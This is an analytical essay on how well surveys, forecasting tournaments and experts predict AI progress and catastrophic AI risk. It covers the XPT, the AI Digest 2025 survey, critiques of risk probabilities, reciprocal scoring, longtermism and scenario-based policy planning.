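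Smaller choices in how surveys are designed and analysed also affect the forecasts. Some participants name the year by which a milestone has a given probability, while others give the probability for a given year. Sarma and colleagues say that such differences in framing can shift the dates by ten to fifteen years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that each respondent gives only three year-probability pairs. Researchers must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves.

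Such effects should largely cancel out when researchers repeat the same questions and methods, so changes between surveys are more trustworthy than any single date. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median forecast for when AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier (12 using Portfolio's rounded dates). AI Impacts ran those surveys fourteen months apart with mostly identical questions, though the later one recruited from six venues instead of two. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Such news can justify a change that large, but if it did, the earlier respondents had not foreseen what their own field would release within a year.

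### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Forecasts of milestones on the way to advanced AI are easier to grade. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month, four-stage process that rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

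The participants answered 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The horizon was therefore at most about three years. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the AI progress that took place:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
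|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose these are the chances the forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. A calibrated forecaster's chances should average 50% over many questions, because progress is sometimes faster than expected and sometimes slower. If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less about one time in 25.

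The superforecasters were probably biased. But all four questions they missed depend on how quickly language models improve, so the misses are weaker evidence of bias than four independent misses would be.

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it was. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better result on AI may reflect a general expectation of rapid change more than any knowledge of language models.

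Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them around the third percentile of the participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Those rules suit many of the questions, which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

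The median of the participants' forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may also have been more accurate than assuming no change, though the evidence for that is weak, and it was no more accurate than extrapolating the trend. So participants forecast better than the public, but little or no better than simple rules.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future to trust. They compared people's accuracy on the resolved questions with the probabilities they gave for human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero. This could mean that short-range forecasting skill is unrelated to long-range views, or that 38 questions measure skill too poorly to reveal a relationship. If luck accounted for 70% of the variance in people's scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as only about 0.16 (0.3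 × √0.3). A study of 169 people would miss a correlation that small nearly half the time.

### Forecasts for a single year

A newer test shortened the horizon to one year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress up to the end of December, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, analysed the results:

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
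|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
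| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been on all five benchmarks and on revenue. It was further off on public concern, which hardly moved. The forecasters also showed some ability to tell which benchmarks would improve most. They expected the largest percentage-point gains on OSWorld and Cybench, which did gain the most, and a fairly small gain on FrontierMath, although scores there had plenty of room to rise.

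"No change" is an easy baseline to beat in a field that moves this fast. Another simple rule is that AI closes half of the remaining gap to 100% within a year. For the four benchmarks scored in percent, this rule gives 86% on SWE-bench Verified, 68% on Cybench, 62% on OSWorld and 62% on FrontierMath. It is closer to the actual results than the median forecast on the first three and much worse on the last. The comparison is unfair because the rule was chosen with the outcomes known, but it shows that a very simple rule can match the crowd's forecasts.

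Revenue was the biggest surprise. Many respondents expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the $6.4 billion the companies were making at the end of 2024. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion. The $4.7 billion was partly out of date because it used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains the low forecasts.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to conclude much.

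Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so they were hardly typical. Yet that half was no more accurate than those who expected such machines later. Epoch AI gives a plausible reason. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores but disagree on how much those scores have to do with advanced AI. Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it will take several decades more, differ largely on that point.

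The survey offers a rough check on the thinking behind *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland co-wrote in which AI takes over AI research and its capabilities grow rapidly. About half of the survey's questions were about benchmarks related to AI research. A scenario describes one path without giving probabilities, so it is natural to grade it by comparing its pace with actual progress. If the scenario has a benchmark score rising by 30 points in a year and the score rises by 20, progress is running at two thirds of the scenario's speed. At that rate, a milestone the scenario puts two years away would take three years.

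By the same measure, actual gains ranged from 0.56 times the survey's median forecast on SWE-bench Verified to 1.74 times on Cybench, with a middle value of 1.06. So the forecasts of a fairly bullish group were about right for benchmarks in 2025. That supports the early part of a scenario like *AI 2027*, but the scenario's later surge depends on AI speeding up research, which one year of benchmark scores can't confirm.

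### Dates that keep moving

People who follow AI closely have changed their forecasts of when it will arrive by decades. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2070, according to his co-author Eli Lifland in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. By 2026, Kokotajlo saw an even chance that a narrower milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, would be reached before 2029.

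The Metaculus community's median date for general AI had moved up to 2033 by 2023, and then seems to have moved earlier still. Sarma and colleagues, in a report that language models drafted and researchers checked, say the site's estimates had gone from fifty years away to five years away as of 2025, which suggests a date around 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032. The community therefore seems to have moved its date a couple of years later, though the 2025 figure is rounded and covers more than one question.

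If forecasters take in news promptly, their next revision should be as likely to move later as earlier, so a change of direction is mildly reassuring. The AI Impacts medians have moved earlier all three times. Chance alone would produce that one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence that researchers were slow to take in the news.

LEAP, the expert panel with a median date of 2050 for AGI, started in June 2025 and surveys its members every month so that researchers can grade the same people's forecasts over several years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the April and May 2026 round, in which the superforecasters' median was 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the experts' median chance of that was 80%. This implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the experts' unconditional median would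 be later than 2050.

The panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make the milestone easier to reach than the AI Impacts one. Yet the panel's date is eight years later than the AI Impacts median for 2024, and about 18 years later than the one on Metaculus. At least one of these forecasts will turn out to be badly wrong. Professional background doesn't explain the disagreement within the panel. In its first three rounds, 32 of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts (7.8%) showed significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

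### No skill, or a bias that someone could correct

Superforecasters and experts in the XPT underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI revenue, and AI researchers keep moving their predicted dates for advanced AI earlier. An error that is always in the same direction is the easiest kind to fix, because forecasters can adjust for it next time, though a sceptic would see this record as guesswork.

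Underestimation alone can't settle which reading is right. Take a forecaster who expects three benchmarks to rise by 10, 20 and 30 points:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast gain | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Actual gain, first world | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Actual gain, second world | 60 | 20 | 40 |

In both worlds, progress is on average twice as fast as forecast. In the first, the forecaster knew which benchmarks would rise most, so doubling the forecasts makes them perfect. In the second, the forecaster lacked that knowledge, and correcting the forecasts can't supply it. The doubled forecasts miss by 40, 20 and 20 points, and guessing 40 for every benchmark would be more accurate.

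AI Digest's respondents look more like the first forecaster, since they picked out the benchmarks that rose most. But a correction also has to work on new questions. If someone had learned from the XPT that people underestimate AI and had raised every gain forecast for 2025 by half, the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have improved and the other three would have got worse. The 2025 respondents were already more bullish than the XPT's participants, so they may have made most of the correction themselves.

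A general rule of expecting more change would not work either, because it would have made the climate forecasts worse. The correction has to be specific to AI, and it is based on a single period of unusually fast progress. If progress slows, the same correction will lead forecasters to overestimate it.

A bigger problem is that such a correction would achieve little. In the XPT, extrapolating the trend was at least as accurate as the participants' median forecast. On the present evidence, AI forecasters who corrected their bias by raising their forecasts to match the trend would do better than before, and better than a forecast of "no change", but only about as well as simple extrapolation.

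When a field moves steadily, that rule still predicts better than assuming no change, so AI progress over a year or two is predictable in the weakest sense. The rule helps much less with the arrival date, because people would still dispute the threshold for advanced AI even if they could forecast METR's trend perfectly.

### What the questions due by 2030 could show

The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. If the underestimation reflects a lasting bias, AI results should again land in the range that participants thought unlikely. Correcting their forecasts based on the results up to 2025 should also improve their scores, and the participants who were most accurate on AI the first time should tend to be most accurate again. If the participants had no skill, the correction shouldn't help, the early leaders should do no better than the others, and simple rules should keep outscoring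 the participants.

Both readings become clearer if someone chooses the correction in advance. The superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to results that should have averaged about 50%. Raising 9.7% to 50% multiplies the odds by 9.3, and raising the experts' 24.6% to 50% multiplies them by 3.1. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. After correction, these forecasts become about 9% and 23%.

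If Bostrom affirms it, the superforecasters' logarithmic score is 4.6 without the correction and 2.5 with it. If he doesn't, the score is 0.01 without and 0.09 with. A "yes" would therefore be strong evidence for the correction, and a "no" only slight evidence against it. Because the factors come from just four related results and the question depends on one man's judgement, this is better as an example of a fair test than as an estimate.

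A question about jobs could show whether experts can forecast better than a simple extension of the trend. LEAP's median expert expects white-collar employment in the United States to grow by 2% by 2030, while extending the trend gives 6.8%. Growth near 2% would mean that the experts correctly predicted a departure from the trend. If growth is near 6.8%, extending the trend will again have been more accurate. If white-collar employment falls sharply, the experts may have underestimated AI again.

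For another LEAP question, experts forecast how panel members will vote in December 2030 on whether AI progress has been closest to a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. On average, they predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid". This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, so the forecast needs to be graded with care. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would give almost the same answer if they expected a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid".

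In the AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast of the wait until machines outdo people at every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 at the end of 2024. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in about 2030. Few people should take that date at face value, since it depends on researchers continuing to be surprised at the same rate until the machines arrive. But the median date should keep moving earlier in the next surveys if researchers have a large and lasting bias toward late dates, whereas later changes should go in either direction if they have now caught up with the news.

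Most of these questions depend on the same few years of AI progress, so the XPT's climate questions for 2030 offer a partial check. The results so far suggest raising the forecasts for AI and lowering those for green hydrogen and carbon capture. If both corrections improve the scores, the evidence that forecasters' bias can be corrected will come from two separate areas of technology.

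## Forecasts of what happens after arrival

People want to know when advanced AI will arrive mainly because of what might follow. Some expect lasting benefits, while others fear a catastrophe that could kill billions of people or everyone. Forecasting which will happen is harder than forecasting the date, because the outcome depends on the date and many other things.

### Why outcomes are harder to forecast than dates

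Suppose a forecaster thinks that advanced AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if it arrives by the end of 2035, when few people would be prepared, and a 2% risk if it arrives between 2036 and 2085. The invented forecast at the start gives these two periods probabilities of 25% and 65%, so the total risk is:

0.25 × 10% + 0.65 × 2% = 3.8%

Another forecaster who accepts both risk estimates but assigns the periods probabilities of 60% and 35% gets an overall risk of 6.7%. An error in the date forecast therefore makes the risk estimate wrong, even if everything else is right.

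The 10% and the 2% are even harder to estimate because they depend on choices nobody has made yet, such as how companies will test their systems and what governments will require of them. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that even estimates of asteroid risk have this problem. Scientists can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits the Earth, but not whether people would deflect it. If people surely would, the risk of extinction is close to zero, but a government that took this as a reason not to prepare would raise the risk again.

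Forecasters often estimate such risks by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, so small errors in each step compound. In 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which gives a 1.6% chance of surviving them all. But a candidate who survives one stage is probably stronger than he looked. If the chance had been 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the other five, the result would have been 16%.

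### The case against using risk probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or a record of good forecasts.

Car insurers estimate risk from past data on many similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change an estimate by 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these provides any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

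A good theory can help scientists forecast events that nobody has recorded, such as an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them. With data from nuclear tests and some physics, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it.

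That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters disagree widely. Participants in the XPT spent months trying to persuade one another, but the median AI expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the published graph.

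The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. titotal describes a survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. At least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

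A good forecasting record may not show whose judgement to trust on catastrophic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting elections carries over to forecasting extinction, and they argue that an ordinary record can't show whether someone exaggerates small risks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of catastrophic risk.

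They object to restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to those the restrictions would hurt, such as companies that want to release their models openly. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to forecasts of AI milestones.

### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about small risks with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but says 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%. F is clearly better, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score.

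With the logarithmic score, their answer is on the order of a hundred million. The calculation depends on the size of F's advantage and the amount of luck that hides it. G's minimum matters only on the 1% of questions whose true probability is below 1%. On those, it lowers G's score by about 0.0025 points on average, so F's average advantage over all questions is 0.01 × 0.0025 = 0.000025 points.

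Luck is far larger. Each forecaster's score on a single question has a variance of about 0.25. Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G answer different questions, so the gap between their averages over n questions each has a standard deviation of √(0.5/n). For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the advantage must be 1.64 times as large as this standard deviation:

n = 1.64² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

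This is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure because their rough calculation leaves out constant factors. With the Brier score, their calculation gives a number on the order of a trillion, and the fuller one gives about 2 trillion.

They conclude that a habit of overestimating small risks is "simply empirically undetectable". That is too strong, because a better test needs far fewer questions:

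| Test | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions, Brier score | About 2 trillion |
| Different questions, logarithmic score | About 2 billion |
| Same questions, logarithmic score | About 140,000 |
| Only questions to which G gives 1% or less, logarithmic score | About 1,400 |

When F and G answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels out. Dropping the questions on which they agree removes 99% of the work. On the remaining 1,400 questions, G's forecasts imply that about 14 events will happen, but only about 7 will.

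The test is even easier if the exaggeration is extreme. Suppose G says 1% about events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 such events happened, so 300 questions with no events would be good evidence against G. The same test would need about 30,000 questions to distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one in a million.

The main obstacle is finding 300 independent questions that resemble extinction from AI. A tester could use questions about floods, coups and volcanoes, but someone who exaggerates those risks might not exaggerate the risk from AI. The lack of a reference class therefore remains a serious objection, but the thought experiment adds less to it than its figure of a hundred million suggests.

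### Grading forecasters against one another

If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it, and a forecast for 2100 can't be scored for decades. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward effort on such questions. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into separate groups, and scores each person by how close their forecast is to another group's median. The XPT used this method for its long-range questions.

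A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth does best by looking for the truth too. But the reward is for agreement. Suppose three people win a prize if they all name the same number of deaths from pandemics in the next century. They win if they all give a carefully researched 500 million, but also if they all say zero. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one participant always does the work, and if everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer.

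In June 2021, 1,284 people took part in a test of the method. They forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. Some competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes, others competed for prizes based on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters, and the rest knew that their accuracy didn't matter. The two groups competing for prizes gave about equally accurate central estimates, and both did better than the third group. Across the full range of estimates, the group scored against the superforecasters did significantly worse than the group scored against the outcomes, but still better than the group with no prizes.

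This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the hard case. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, the setup was closer to a different method, which grades people against a stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters on the panel competed for accuracy on questions that would resolve within weeks, so they still had a reason to predict what would actually happen. In a second study, two teams predicted each other's estimates of how 13 Covid-19 policies would affect deaths. Nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that governments didn't adopt, so that study shows how to use the method but not whether the teams' estimates were accurate.

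Narayanan and Kapoor add that the XPT's published medians now give future participants an obvious number to copy. A simplified version of Karger and colleagues' own model shows the problem. Suppose a forecaster loses points for the squared distance from what she believes and for the squared distance from what she expects others to say. Her best report is an average of the two numbers, weighted by how much she cares about each. If she believes the risk is 0.01%, expects others to say 0.38%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should report:

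(1 × 0.01% + 3 × 0.38%) / 4 ≈ 0.29%

The model avoids this problem only by assuming that each participant gets independent and unbiased evidence, so that her best guess about the others' views is also her best guess about the truth. That assumption may be reasonable for forecasts of next month's oil price. But when the question is about extinction, most participants share the same few arguments, and their agreement may show only that they know one another's views.

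### Refusing to give a number

Governments still have to decide what to do about AI. As with the arrival date, a government that rejects a precaution without giving a probability of harm is acting as if the risk were low. If it states a probability, other people can at least challenge it.

A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that uncertainty about the risk also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about that. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agrees, but adds that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

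Estimates that differ widely can still settle some decisions. If every serious estimate lies between 0.1% and 12%, everyone should accept a precaution that is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01% and reject one that is worthwhile only above 20%. The estimates don't settle whether to take a precaution that is worthwhile only above 2%, and many of the most disputed policies may be of this kind.

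Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to start forecasting it. They also argue that scoring rules encourage uncertain forecasters to give high answers. A forecaster who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.01%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 10%, can expect the best score by reporting the average. That is about 1%, a hundred times the figure she considers most likely. But reporting the average doesn't exaggerate the risk, since anyone deciding whether to pay for protection should use it too. The possibility of a 10% risk is the main reason to buy protection.

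Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that even if better methods improve forecasts only slightly, and only one to five years ahead, the expected number of lives saved would be massive. That is plausible, but the estimate depends on uncertain numbers and on governments acting on the forecasts.

These replies don't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument, which is more about democracy than forecasting. Unlike a private investor, who can act on a hunch, a government that restricts what people may build owes them a reason they could accept. A forecast of 3% may not be a good enough reason, even if it is the best available estimate.

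### Effects that fade over centuries

The difficulty grows when people try to influence the very distant future. Longtermism is the view that the right choice today usually depends mainly on its effects on the far future, which may contain vastly more people than are alive now. Critics reply that these effects are almost impossible to predict. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines whether our ability to predictably influence the future shrinks more slowly than the future's importance grows.

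He sees good reasons for pessimism. Forecasts get worse at longer horizons, social systems may be as sensitive to small changes as the weather, and there are few historical examples of people correctly predicting events even centuries ahead. He knows of no data set for measuring the accuracy of forecasts more than a hundred years ahead.

Tarsney concentrates on attempts to make a lasting difference, such as preventing a catastrophe that would destroy civilisation. Later events can undo such a difference in two ways. Civilisation might survive this century thanks to someone's efforts and then perish in the next. Or the world might have reached the better state anyway, for example if another intelligent species had eventually replaced humanity. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events". If they have a constant chance r of happening each year, then:

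chance that the difference still remains after t years ≈ e^(−rt)

If r, the yearly chance that the difference ends, is 1 in 1,000, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a 0.005% chance of lasting ten thousand. On average it lasts 1/r years, which here is a thousand.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper describes the comparison at its centre. Spending $1 million on public health in poor countries produces 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Spending it on research to prevent pandemics might slightly reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. As an illustration, suppose that a surviving civilisation would always have ten billion healthy people. This table gives the reduction in the chance of extinction that the research would need to achieve in order to match the public health programme:

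| Yearly chance of a nullifying event | Average duration of the difference | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 1 in a trillion |

Even if the effects fade quickly, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be enough. But nobody could measure whether a research grant lowers that risk by one in a billion, one in a trillion or not at all.

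Tarsney uses two models of the far future. In one, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. In the other, it spreads to other stars, and the potential value of civilisation grows with the cube of time. In simplified versions of these models, a change to the future that lasts ten times as long has 10 times the total value if humanity stays on Earth and 10,000 times the total value if it spreads.

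This makes the answer depend heavily on unlikely possibilities. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that r is 1 in 1,000 and sees a 0.1% chance that it is 1 in a million. If humanity stays on Earth, that 0.1% possibility accounts for half of the expected value. If humanity spreads to other stars, it accounts for all but about a billionth of it.

In a talk, Tarsney described longtermism as "mostly robust" to the epistemic challenge within his model, even though he chose factual assumptions that were unfavourable to it. But on some plausible views of the world, the case for longtermism depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor object to the same kind of reasoning, comparing it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Tarsney also assumes that people should maximize expected value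 and can assign a precise probability to everything that matters. Many critics of AI risk estimates would reject the second assumption.

One reply to the epistemic challenge is that some states of the world persist once reached. If humanity dies out, it is easy to forecast that there will still be no humans a million years later. In that respect, extinction is more predictable than the effects of a new law or a change in values, which later generations can reverse.

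This reply answers only half of the challenge. For preventing extinction to matter in the distant future, extinction must be permanent and the surviving civilisation must also last. Preventing a catastrophe from AI in 2040 achieves much less if another catastrophe is likely by 2100. The reply also doesn't help with the probabilities that Narayanan and Kapoor question, because extinction would be permanent however likely it is.

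### Planning without reliable probabilities

Sarma and colleagues, in their RAND report, advise governments to use AI forecasts the way defence planners use scenarios. Planners choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and need preparation. For example, they work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan before everyone agrees on its probability. This approach still involves probability, because planners have to judge what is plausible. But they need only judge roughly whether a scenario is likely enough to plan for, which is much easier to defend than a choice between 0.4% and 3%.

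They also recommend deciding in advance which developments should make a government review its plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners who had assumed a late arrival should reconsider.

Sarma and colleagues warn against making such triggers automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, but none of these alone changed policy dramatically. Meaningful thresholds are hard to define in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But if a trigger only prompts a review, a government can hold the review and do nothing.

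Different policies also need different triggers. Security measures should take effect as soon as an AI system demonstrates a dangerous capability, even if no company has released it. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on employment, as long as governments build the necessary programmes beforehand. Expertise in testing AI systems is useful whatever happens, so governments can invest in it now.

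Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to estimate how a decision would change the outcome, because a 20% risk means little to someone who doesn't know whether a policy would lower it. But these estimates can confuse a policy's effect with the conditions that prompt it. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates. Forecasters might expect more deaths in a country that requires masks, even if they believe masks save lives, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is severe. Restrictions on AI could look dangerous for the same reason. Forecasters can avoid this problem by assuming that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same.

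In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes a more explicit way to describe what experts don't know. He imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But the evidence guarantees only that one of the six sides has a star, and up to four could have one. Lohn uses "Belief" for the strength of the evidence for an outcome, here 1/6, and "Plausibility" for what remains after subtracting the evidence against it from 1, here 4/6, with the gap between them representing ignorance.

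Two experts who both put the risk of catastrophe at 25% may therefore mean very different things:

| | Evidence for catastrophe | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mostly ignorant expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence, which gives 25% in both rows. The well-informed expert has no more to learn, whereas research could completely change the other expert's mind. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

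Asking the two questions takes almost no effort and could show what experts disagree about, but the combined result can depend heavily on the rule used to combine their answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will occur. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, combining them gives a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts would still be trying "to quantify the unknowable". Experts also have much less practice at judging Belief and Plausibility than at judging probabilities.

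A government must also turn the two numbers into a decision. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 5%, the government can't tell whether to take it from a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32, because 5% lies between them. Research into the risk may be worth paying for before the government decides, if there is time to wait for the results.
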